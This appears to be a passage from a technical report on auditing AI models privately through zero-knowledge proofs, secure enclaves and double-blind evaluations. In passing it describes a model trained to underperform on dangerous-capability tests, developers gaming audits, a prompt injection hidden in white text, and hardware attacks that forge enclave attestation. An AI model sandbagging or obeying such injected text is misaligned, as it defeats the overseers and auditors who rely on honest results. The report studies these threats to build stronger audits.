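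How the developer combines the proofs determines what they reveal. The simplest option is to publish every proof along with the model's answers. Anyone can then recount the score or work out things the developer did not report, such as that a face-recognition model with high overall accuracy does much worse on women. A rival could also train a model on the answers. To prevent this, the developer can make one more proof, showing that all the individual proofs are valid and that the score follows from them, and publish only that proof and the score. Someone then has to check the marking program, and each kind of test needs its own. Marking a multiple-choice test only requires comparing letters, but a programming test such as HumanEval would need a proof that the model's code ran and gave the right results.

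In 2024, the cost limited this method to tiny models.

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Size of the prover's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit recogniser | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 14 megabytes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 megabytes |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 16 gigabytes |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 gigabytes |

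A language model needs a proof for every token. At the proving speed for nanoGPT, the running case's million tokens would take 88 years on one machine, and nanoGPT has less than a millionth of the weights of the model in that case. FlashProve would need a little over five GPU-hours, by the estimate in the previous section. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) still judged such proofs orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use with leading models, and none of the four vendors it examined offered them. FlashProve appeared two months later and removed most of the cost objection for a 2,000-prompt audit.

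FlashProve proves individual replies, but the regulator wants to know how many break the rules. A proof can cover that count only if a program does the marking. If that program is a second language model, the proof has to cover its work too, which could double the amount of proving. If people do the marking, the auditor can sign their 2,000 decisions, but the proof can show only that the total matches those decisions.

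### Linking the score to a served reply

An attestation covers only the model that took the test. A customer who later doubts a reply can challenge the developer to prove that the attested model produces it. South and colleagues call this approach "predict, then prove" because the developer replies immediately and makes the proof later if someone asks. They suggest that the customer could pay for the proof and collect a reward, held in escrow, if the developer fails to provide it.

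This guarantee is weaker than a proof attached to every reply, because it shows only that the developer has a model that can produce the reply, not that the developer used that model at the time. A model that needs less compute often gives the same answer to an easy question, so the developer could reply with that model and then pass the challenge with the attested one. Random challenges on varied prompts would still expose a developer that regularly used a model with different answers.

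### Proving what went into a model

A developer that wants to hide its use of a book could commit to a clean dataset that it never trained on. A convincing proof therefore has to connect the dataset to the weights. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, do this with a system called ZkAudit:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example.
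2. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the examples, so the developer can't use the order to plant hidden behaviour.
3. Starting from random weights or a public model, the developer trains in small batches. For each batch, it proves that it calculated the predictions, the gradients and the new weights correctly.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor chooses a function $F(\text{data}, \text{weights})$. The developer publishes the result with a proof that it ran $F$ on the committed data and weights.

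Like FlashProve, ZkAudit works with whole numbers, and training changes weights by tiny amounts, so careless rounding does a lot of damage. Dividing 7 by 4 and discarding the remainder gives 1, although 2 is closer. To enforce rounding to the nearest whole number $b$ when dividing $a$ by $c$, ZkAudit requires

$$2a + c = 2cb + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c$$

For 7 divided by 4, the rounded quotient $b$ is 2, since $14 + 4 = 8 \times 2 + 2$. Discarding remainders instead of rounding made three image models 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points less accurate. With proper rounding and enough precision, models trained under ZkAudit came within 0.7 points of the accuracy of ordinary training on three image datasets. Proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

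Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried four audits on image classifiers and a small film recommender.

| Audit | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Does the system rank an item lower than its own model implies? | $0.42 for an answer within 5 percentage points, $10.59 within 1 |
| Counterfactual | How would recommendations change if the inputs or training settings changed? | $8,456, mostly for training twice |
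| Copyright | Does any training image resemble the rights holder's image? | $108 for about 1,000 images |
| Demographic | Which groups appear in the training data? | $108 for about 1,000 images |

The copyright audit does not prove that a work was absent from the training data. It compares features that a program extracts from each image, so a heavily altered copy could pass. It also covers only the training that the developer proved. The image models were fine-tuned, and if a developer starts from a public model, the audit does not cover the data used to train that model.

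ZkAudit hides the weights and data but reveals the architecture, and its published commitments show the number of training examples. The paper adds a random salt to the hash of the weights. The data needs a salt too. Without one, a novelist could check whether the training data included an exact copy of a book, but an outsider with a patient's record could also learn that it was in a medical dataset. Each audit result reveals some information, and a developer can refuse a function that would reveal too much.

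### Proofs of training in 2026

Training is much harder to prove than a single output because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and many steps involve randomness (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Systems have improved since ZkAudit, but those for large models prove narrower claims.

| System | Weights in the model | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (2024) | 3.5 million | Training steps | Up to 328 seconds per image |
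| Kaizen (2024) | 10.1 million | Training steps | 882 seconds per step |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | Up to 13 billion | Fine-tuning steps for a small add-on | About 250 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One measurement after training | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | One measurement after training | 131 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days. *VeriLoRA* (2025) saves work by proving LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes the same approach and reports 16.8 seconds per step for a small set of added weights, or about two days for 10,000 steps. Either method could help an auditor who fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, because it would show that the developer did the fine-tuning. Neither proves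 how the developer trained the original model. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights to a dataset in under a second, which is far too little time to check the training itself.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the model's finished weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token. The system doesn't prove the training itself, although its name stands for "proof of training", so the computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training took. An auditor could use it to test for a particular book, since an unusually low loss on a passage suggests that the model has memorised it. A normal loss doesn't show that the book was absent, because models don't memorise everything they train on. The proving times are provisional, because Liang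 and colleagues timed the main operations separately on synthetic data and added up the results.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, is the most ambitious proposal. During training, the developer would commit to samples of its intermediate numbers, while devices on the network recorded hashes of the traffic between machines. The auditor would later pick random entries, and the developer would prove that each was correct. If 1% of the entries were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss all of them with probability of about $10^{-20}$. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. An earlier estimate for existing methods was about 500,000 times the cost of training.

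Nobody has built this system, and its designers expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. They list 13 open problems and consider a proof of backpropagation, the step that calculates gradients, the riskiest. They say nobody has demonstrated one for a model with at least a million weights. This conflicts with the results for Kaizen and ZkAudit, but the models in those results are tens of thousands of times smaller than the target. The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't yet cover the training of many leading models.

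### A true score on a known test

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer who knows the test questions in advance can prepare a model for them and produce a valid proof of a misleading score. One model in the paper was more than 99% accurate on the audit's data and less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. A proof of training would not have helped, because the developer can follow the training procedure exactly on data chosen to raise the test score. Six of the nine earlier proof schemes examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

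Most of these experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and the results on neural networks are preliminary. But contamination already inflates language models' scores, so the problem is likely to affect them too.

Luck and colleagues' solution is to change the order. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then draws new questions at random, and the developer proves the score on those. With $n$ questions, the chance that the score differs from the model's true accuracy by more than $\delta$ is at most

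$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 questions, the chance that a model's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than 2 percentage points is less than one in a thousand. An auditor who wants 80% accuracy could therefore pass any model that scores at least 78%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would almost never fail, and one below 76% would almost never pass.

The running case has only 2,000 prompts, so the margin for the same level of confidence is about 4.4 percentage points. If 200 replies (10%) broke the rules, the regulator could conclude that the true rate was below about 14.4%, provided the auditor had drawn the prompts at random from the kind it cares about. If the auditor had picked them by hand, the result would apply only to those prompts. The developer also sees the prompts when it runs the model, so the auditor needs a new set for each audit.

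Some properties can be proved without test questions, so a developer can't pass by having the model memorise them. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this for the fairness of models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. It measures fairness as the gap between two groups' approval rates, and calculates an upper limit on this gap from the model's weights and summary figures about the groups, such as census averages. Proving the limit took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights. An earlier method based on proofs of individual decisions would have taken an estimated 343,000 seconds for a model with 62,000 weights. The limit can be much higher than the real gap, so a fair model may fail. The result also depends on the summary figures being right for the people the model makes decisions about.

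### Scores that nobody publishes

Fresh questions don't stop a developer from proving only its good scores. A model with a true accuracy of 78% has about a 5% chance of scoring 85 or more on a test of 100 questions. If the developer runs 20 such tests, the chance of at least one score that high is about two in three. It could then publish that score with a valid proof, and outsiders couldn't tell that the developer had run 19 other tests.

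The auditor can prevent this by choosing the tests and counting any missing proof as a failure. South and colleagues' escrow idea could also apply, with the developer losing a deposit if it doesn't prove its score on an agreed test. The regulator should accept scores only for the version that customers will use. Otherwise, the developer could commit to 20 versions and report the best score.

### Behaviour that no formula describes

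Zero-knowledge proofs cover only properties that someone has written down as a calculation. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) present these proofs as evidence for auditors to assess against the law, not as a replacement for auditors. They think full zero-knowledge proofs suit occasional audits on demand, while methods that need less computation, such as random sampling, suit continuous monitoring.

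A human tester in the running case might notice that the model refuses a request but answers the same request split into three innocent questions. A fixed function over 2,000 single prompts would miss this. The tester can still explore freely and ask the developer to prove the replies that matter. This would stop the developer from denying those replies later, but no proof can show that the tester would have found nothing else.

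A valid proof about training can also fail to ensure the protection it is meant to support. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, and developers can prove that they followed a training method designed to provide it. Luck and colleagues showed that this protection becomes much weaker if the developer repeats a person's records in the dataset. They suggest each person could sign their own record so the proof could rule out duplicates, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

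### Tests that have to stay secret

Keeping the questions from everyone except the developer is fairly easy. South and colleagues propose publishing a hash of a private test along with separate proofs of facts about it, because a score on an unknown test means little by itself. In the running case, the auditor could publish a salted hash of its 2,000 prompts before the developer commits to a model, then give the developer the prompts after it commits. This order would prevent the developer from tuning the model to the prompts and the auditor from choosing prompts to suit the model. The regulator would receive the count, both commitments and a proof, without seeing the prompts.

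Hiding the prompts from the developer takes another technique, such as secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against cheating, could require up to 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network charges. Running a finished model takes far less work than training one, but the model in this report's recurring example is vastly larger than that image network. Secure enclaves avoid most of this communication by running the model and the test inside one protected machine.

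## How secure enclaves keep a model hidden during a test

A secure enclave hides its memory from the computer's operator, so the developer can load its weights and the auditor can load its prompts without either seeing the other's data. But this protection depends on the chip's security, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly broken the security of the chips that auditors would use.

Current server chips protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. Normally the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, can read everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are designed to prevent that. Intel's older SGX protects a single program.

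### From the chip to the signed report

Trask and colleagues explain why people can trust an enclave, starting with how the chip is made. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip, as long as the secret numbers haven't leaked.

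The chip protects data with a different key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory, so an operator who reads the memory finds only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it saves to disk.

The enclave also has to show outsiders which software it is running. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The firmware hashes the kernel (the core of the operating system), and this continues up to the test program. The hashes are called measurements, and a common way to combine them is a chain:

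$$m_k = H(m_{k-1} \,\|\, H(L_k))$$

Here $L_k$ is the file that contains layer $k$. Changing any layer changes every later value. Tampering can't go undetected, because the layer below records each layer's hash before that layer starts running.

Attestation is the step in which the chip signs a report of the final measurement $m$:

$$A = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, e)$$

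The nonce is a random number that the person checking the report has just chosen. Without it, an operator could run the expected software once, save the report and present it again after installing different software. The last item, $e$, is a public key that the enclave created when it started. Only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with $e$.

The developer and the auditor each check that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the nonce is the one they sent, and that the measurement is the one they expected. They send their secrets only if all three checks succeed.

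The report also has to show whether the chip runs old firmware with known flaws. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains how AMD prevents an outdated chip from claiming to be up to date. The chip hashes its secret seed many times to make the signing key, and newer firmware gets the seed after fewer hashes. In simplified form, version 10 gets it after 245 hashes and version 11 after 244. Someone who breaks into version 10 can hash once more to get version 9's seed, but can't undo a hash to get version 11's. An auditor who accepts only version 11 or later should therefore be safe from flaws in version 10.

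### The running case in an enclave

Adapted to the running case, Trask and colleagues' procedure has six steps. The published commitments are an addition to their design.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, and the auditor publishes a salted hash of its 2,000 prompts. They agree that only the count will leave the enclave.
2. One of them rents a server and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special rights.
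3. Each side sends a nonce and checks the signed report.
4. The developer sends its encrypted weights and the program that runs the model. The auditor sends its encrypted prompts and marking program. Software in the enclave recomputes both commitments and stops if either differs from the published value.
5. Each side reviews the other's program. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
6. The model writes its million tokens of replies, and the marking program counts the ones that break the rules. The enclave signs the count, releases it and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

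If people have to mark the replies, the enclave must send them to the auditor, as in an ordinary test. The developer still doesn't see the prompts.

The calculation runs on a GPU, which needs its own protection. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains that an enclave covering only the main processor leaves the weights and activations exposed once they move to the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the GPU but still relies on an Intel or AMD enclave for the rest of the system. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the running case's 400 gigabytes of weights would need at least five. Trask and colleagues have tested their design on a single H100 and describe clusters of protected GPUs as the next milestone.

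### Releasing a key instead of a model

The developer can send its encrypted weights days before the test, as long as it holds back the key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE published in September 2026. The enclave asks a program called a key broker for a single-use challenge, similar to a nonce. The enclave's report ties this challenge to the measurement of the enclave's software and to a key for receiving secrets. The broker checks the report's signatures and freshness, and checks that its certificates are valid and haven't been revoked. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that enclave can open. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

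OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Outsiders can run the public test suite, but all 91 of its tests use made-up certificates, and none checks a GPU's signature. The tests can show that the code follows its own rules, but a developer would need a separate test on the machine that will hold its model's weights.

### Software with no way out

A valid report identifies the software in an enclave but doesn't show that the software is safe. An enclave could run a program that copies the auditor's prompts to the developer, and the chip would still sign an accurate report of it. In another example, from Trask and colleagues, the enclave allows remote login, so an administrator can change the code after the auditor has checked the report. The enclave must therefore have no remote login, keyboard or screen, and its programs must not be able to send out anything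 the parties haven't agreed to.

The auditor also needs to connect the measurement, a 32-byte value, to readable code. Reproducible builds make this possible. The developers publish the software's source, and anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file and therefore the same measurement. The auditor can compile the source itself or rely on someone else to do it, and one honest person who gets a different value is enough to expose a substitute.

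Checking what code does is difficult if the code is secret. A developer's program for running its model may reveal the architecture, and an auditor's marking program may reveal the auditor's method. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its program if the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that sends a message over the network. The auditor then knows, without reading the developer's hidden code, that it can't send the auditor's prompts out. But hidden marking code could still smuggle information about the weights into the result, so the parties also have to limit what the result can contain.

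In their test of a Google model, Trask and colleagues could not meet all of these conditions. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and neither inspection nor the approved list covered all of it. The auditor knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce Google's builds of the operating system exactly, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the report, so the auditor had to trust the developer more than the design intends.

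### Changes after launch and diverted connections

Attestation covers the software that was present when the enclave started. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, point out that this suits a fixed test but not a person who writes new commands as they work. An auditor with white-box access might read some activations, then devise and run a new experiment, which a measurement taken at startup cannot cover. Existing systems therefore usually block interactive access.

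Bing and colleagues instead divide the enclave in two. The person works in one part with references to the data. The data stays in the other part, which runs the person's commands and controls what the person may see. The enclave then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the recorded commands followed the agreed rules, so the person doesn't have to reveal the commands. Auditors could use this design to fine-tune a model or examine its internals without holding the weights. Its security depends on the rules, and writing rules that allow useful experiments but prevent leaks is harder than approving a fixed program.

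Even a correct report can come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which showed that an attacker can silently divert a connection so that a customer checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The protocol checks what software a server runs but not which server it is. An auditor could reduce the risk by accepting reports only from chips that the parties have listed in advance.

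### Who must be trusted

The trusted computing base is every component in which a flaw could break the enclave's guarantees. It includes the chip, its firmware, the operating system and the programs that run the test. A smaller base is easier to check, but an enclave for a language model has a large one because it needs a complete operating system and GPU software.

| Party | What it could do | How far others can check |
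|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Certify a fake chip, or leave a flaw in closed firmware | Very little |
| Operator of the server | Attach a device to the memory, or exploit a flaw in the chip | Attestation detects changed software, not a device on the memory |
| Authors of the enclave's software | Leave a way for secrets to get out | Outsiders can read the source and rebuild it |
| Verification service | Approve a false report | Each party can check the report itself |
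| Developer and auditor | Hide a leak in their own programs | Each reviews the other's code, or limits what the hidden parts can do |

Trask and colleagues argue that the operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees. They accept that outsiders can't inspect the lowest layers of firmware, but note that these are the same for every customer, so an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim. This is a good argument against an operator who stays within the rules of the hardware, but it doesn't hold if the operator can find and exploit a flaw alone.

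### A signed record for an outsider

Someone who took no part in a test can also use attestation to check it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system for public agencies that use a language model to help judge grant proposals. The agency keeps the model and its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please the model. But an applicant with a low score may want evidence that the agency used the approved model on the real proposal.

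The agency first publishes a signed manifest with hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, instructions and software. A program then cleans each proposal, because an applicant could hide an instruction such as "assign maximum score" in white text. The enclave scores the cleaned version. It produces a signed record that includes hashes of the original file, the cleaned text and the output, along with the scores, the measurement, the attestation report and the time. Anyone with this record and the manifest can make five checks:

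1. The report's signature leads back to the chip maker.
2. The measurement matches the manifest, so the enclave loaded the approved model and rules.
3. The hash of the output matches the scores, so nobody changed them afterwards.
4. The hash of the original file matches the proposal that the applicant submitted.
5. The time comes from a trusted service and is earlier than the complaint.

An applicant could do this, or an appeals board could do it for them. None of the checks reveals the model or the scoring rules. But the record also includes an unsalted hash of the model's full input, which an applicant could use to confirm that a leaked copy of the rules and instructions was genuine.

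The cleaning happens outside the enclave, so a dishonest agency could remove a proposal's best paragraph before the text reached the model. An auditor can detect this from the hashes only by repeating the cleaning and getting the same text. The agency also writes the manifest, though Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it. A valid record doesn't prove that the scores were fair or sensible, because a biased model produces one too.

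In the running case, the same kind of record could contain the commitment to the weights, the hash of the prompts, the hash of the replies and the count. The regulator could check all of it without the weights or the prompts. The record would support both the identity claim and the output claim, provided the chip's signing key is still secret.

### Attacks through the memory

Attackers have stolen these signing keys by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and its memory to read the traffic between them. The memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's server chips is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated data without decrypting it.

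Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used this against the Intel program that certifies attestation keys. To make a signature, the program picks a one-time secret number $k$ and looks up values in a table, a few bits of $k$ at a time. The researchers recorded the scrambled form of each table entry, then watched which ones the program read. With a table of 16 entries, for example, each look-up reveals four bits, so 64 look-ups reveal a 256-bit number. The signature itself consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$. If $h$ is the hash of the signed message and $n$ is a public constant, the private key $d$ follows from

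$$d = \frac{sk - h}{r} \pmod n$$

The researchers needed only one signature to recover the key, which let them sign a report for any software on any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI programs without protection, by using a report from a different computer's GPU. Their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated the price of such a setup at around $170,000.

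WireTap, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, worked on older memory. It extracted a machine's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. In another attack, Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a module costing less than 50 euros to redirect memory addresses and access protected data.

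In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploit a different weakness, which is that the chips cannot detect whether encrypted data in memory is current. Their device discards selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker prepared. On Intel TDX, they used this to take control of the tables that map memory addresses, then scrambled the settings of another customer's virtual machine. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, which lets the operator read the machine's memory. They could then restore the original settings, and the attestation status never changed. The operator in the running case could therefore read the weights and prompts that both sides sent after checking the report.

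### Attacks without opening the server

Several recent attacks on AMD chips require control of the server's software, which any operator has, but no physical access. When an AMD server starts, a security processor sets up a table recording which virtual machine owns each piece of memory. In Fabricked, researchers at ETH Zurich changed the routing inside the chip so that the table was never written, although the processor reported success. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from the same project, redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls.

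Shen and Qin found a way to run their own code on the security processor of AMD's Milan chips, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and recovered the seed from which the chips derive their signing keys. AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly stopped it from writing to them, and the write access was enough to recover the seed. Anyone who has the seed can calculate the key for every firmware version, so requiring recent firmware no longer helps. An auditor should probably refuse reports from Milan chips.

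The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes StackWarp, an attack that corrupts a value a protected machine uses to keep track of its work. The attack in *SKYFALL* reads traces of protected data left in the processor's cache. The table compares all nine attacks.

| Attack | Year | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
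| WireTap | 2025 | Device on the memory, second-hand parts | Intel SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Device on the memory, under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel SGX, with AMD also affected |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Device on the memory, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | 2026 | One short visit to install a $159 device, plus control of the software | Control of Intel TDX virtual machines and forged reports |
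| StackWarp | 2026 | Control of the software | Control of an AMD virtual machine and keys from inside it |
| Fabricked | 2026 | Control of the software | Access to AMD protected memory and forged reports |
| BadFuse (Shen and Qin) | 2026 | Control of the software and firmware | Root seed of AMD Milan chips and forged reports |
| Mior | 2026 | Control of the software | Access to AMD protected memory and forged reports |
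| Skyfall | 2026 | Control of the software | Data from AMD virtual machines |

### What the vendors say, and what an auditor can do

The chip makers treat the two groups of attacks differently. AMD released fixes for StackWarp and Fabricked, and assigned Skyfall an official vulnerability number. Intel and AMD consider attacks that use a device connected to the memory to be outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel did not plan to issue vulnerability numbers for WireTap and Battering RAM, and took the same position on newer processors in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD has no plans to fix TEE.fail either, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also knew of no use of the attack outside research. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the companies responded similarly to DDRop, which has a more limited effect on AMD chips.

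The vendors have been open about this limit, but it matters a lot for audits because an enclave is supposed to protect secrets from the operator, who can most easily open the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access. Software updates won't solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory encryption hardware. Intel says a stronger integrity setting on its newer chips helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop can still forge reports with that setting on.

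An attacker who takes a key from one cheap server could use it to impersonate an enclave anywhere. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature can't show whether the key is still inside the chip or in an attacker's hands. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend accepting only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel similarly suggests that operators show which chips they control by identifying their certificates.

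Both measures depend on choosing the operator well. If the developer in the running example ran the server, it could try to read the prompts or forge the count, and the regulator would again have to trust the developer. If the auditor ran the server, it could try to steal weights worth far more than the test. A cloud company with no stake in the result is a better choice. The parties could list its chips in advance, require the latest firmware, and keep the secrets in the enclave only as long as the test takes. With those precautions, stealing anything would take a determined insider, so an enclave offers much better protection than a promise not to log the traffic.

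### Enclaves between rival states

A neutral operator is harder to find when the two sides are governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's AI systems. Both governments could approve the test code and run it in an enclave. The enclave would also hash the model's weights and code, and inspectors would compare this hash with one from the deployed system to confirm that the tested and deployed models are the same.

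Scher and Thiergart think this is nearly solved in theory but doubt that existing chips could resist a state. A government can afford much better equipment than a $159 device, and it can order a data centre or chip maker to cooperate. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a Chinese inspector would have little reason to assume the operator and manufacturer weren't colluding. Scher and Thiergart warn that if the flaws in current hardware can't be repaired, secure tests between states could be several years away.

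In the meantime, they suggest less technical methods. Inspectors could watch the tests in person, or both countries could run them in a data centre that each trusts not to leak. These methods could also give inspectors deeper access, such as the ability to fine-tune the model. But they expose more people to the secrets, and the countries would first have to agree on a building and on who guards it.

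Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware called FlexHEG for this situation. They would seal each AI chip and its memory in a case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could check claims about the work and sign the results. If anyone tried to open the case, it would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip. An attacker would have to get through the case to reach the memory connections that TEE.fail and DDRop exploit.

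The design would be open source, so each country could inspect it instead of trusting the other's manufacturers. The countries would also have to monitor manufacturing, because a published design doesn't show that a factory followed it. The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them, for example by refusing to run a model outside approved machines or by stopping work if its owner skipped a security update. A group of states could jointly control those rules.

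Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Neither proposal solves the problem of a developer training a model to do badly on purpose. The hardware would correctly certify a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and the other country would draw the wrong conclusion. Petrie and colleagues say the hardware might be able to verify that no such training took place, but that this would be very hard without exposing how the model was made.

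## Double-blind evaluations in practice

In a double-blind evaluation, the developer does not see the prompts and the auditor does not see the weights. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, has helped run such tests in secure enclaves. Its 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) was a rehearsal that used only public material. In 2026, Google loaded a commercial model into an enclave, and two outside evaluators tested it with prompts they kept from Google.

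### The 2024 rehearsal

Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, instead of one of its own models. The institute supplied five questions from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, instead of a confidential test. The partners wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a program and run it on files they kept hidden from each other.

They used PySyft, OpenMined's open-source Python library. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a server on each side that held the real file and a mock of it. A mock has the same format as the real file but invented contents. For example, a mock question set has the same columns, filled with made-up questions. The test then went through five steps:

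1. A researcher studied the mocks and used them to write and debug a test program.
2. The researcher submitted the program with rules about its inputs, who would receive its output, and when it could run.
3. Staff at both organisations read the program, checked the enclave's attestation report and approved the run.
4. Each server sent its real file over an encrypted connection to the enclave, a Microsoft Azure machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100.
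5. The enclave ran the program, sent the result to the researcher, deleted what was left and shut down.

The evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The computers needed only 71 seconds of that, about 4%, to move the files, run the test and return the result. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. This would probably take longer in other cases, since both sides here had agreed to take part and had nothing at stake. Participants said there was too much technical detail and asked for something like the padlock icon in web browsers.

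### Approving code with parts blacked out

Each side had to read the program before approving it, which is a problem when the program itself is secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that in 2024 Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code and the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture. Neither exposure mattered because the files were public, but both would matter in a real audit.

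In the 2026 design, each side can black out its secret lines of code as long as those lines call only functions on the approved list. Trask and colleagues check this with a tool called syft-restrict. The list reveals little, because the program that runs a language model is mostly ordinary operations from public libraries like PyTorch, and the secret is how the developer combines them.

The developer can also publish a mock interface, which accepts the same requests as the real model and returns replies in the same format, so that the auditor can write and test its program against it. If the model takes ordinary chat requests, the developer can skip the mock and name the standard interface the model uses.

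The list limits where data can go, but not what the code computes. Hidden lines could recognise a dangerous prompt using only permitted arithmetic, then pass it to a second, more cautious model that the developer had loaded alongside the first. The prompt would stay secret, but its reply would come from the wrong model. To rule this out, the auditor would have to read all the code or check the replies another way, such as by replay.

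### Testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Google announced the new tests in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of Google's 2.5 models, which had been generally available since July 2025.

AVERI, the auditing institute, took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. No model had processed them before, and if AVERI had run an ordinary API test, MLCommons could no longer have counted them as unseen. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

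The enclave for AVERI's test was a Google Cloud machine with Intel's TDX protecting its main memory and one H100 with 80 gigabytes of protected GPU memory. Google streamed the weights into the enclave. Google's program for running the model exchanged data with the rest of the test through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine without a network. Using such a socket doesn't stop a program from also opening a network connection.

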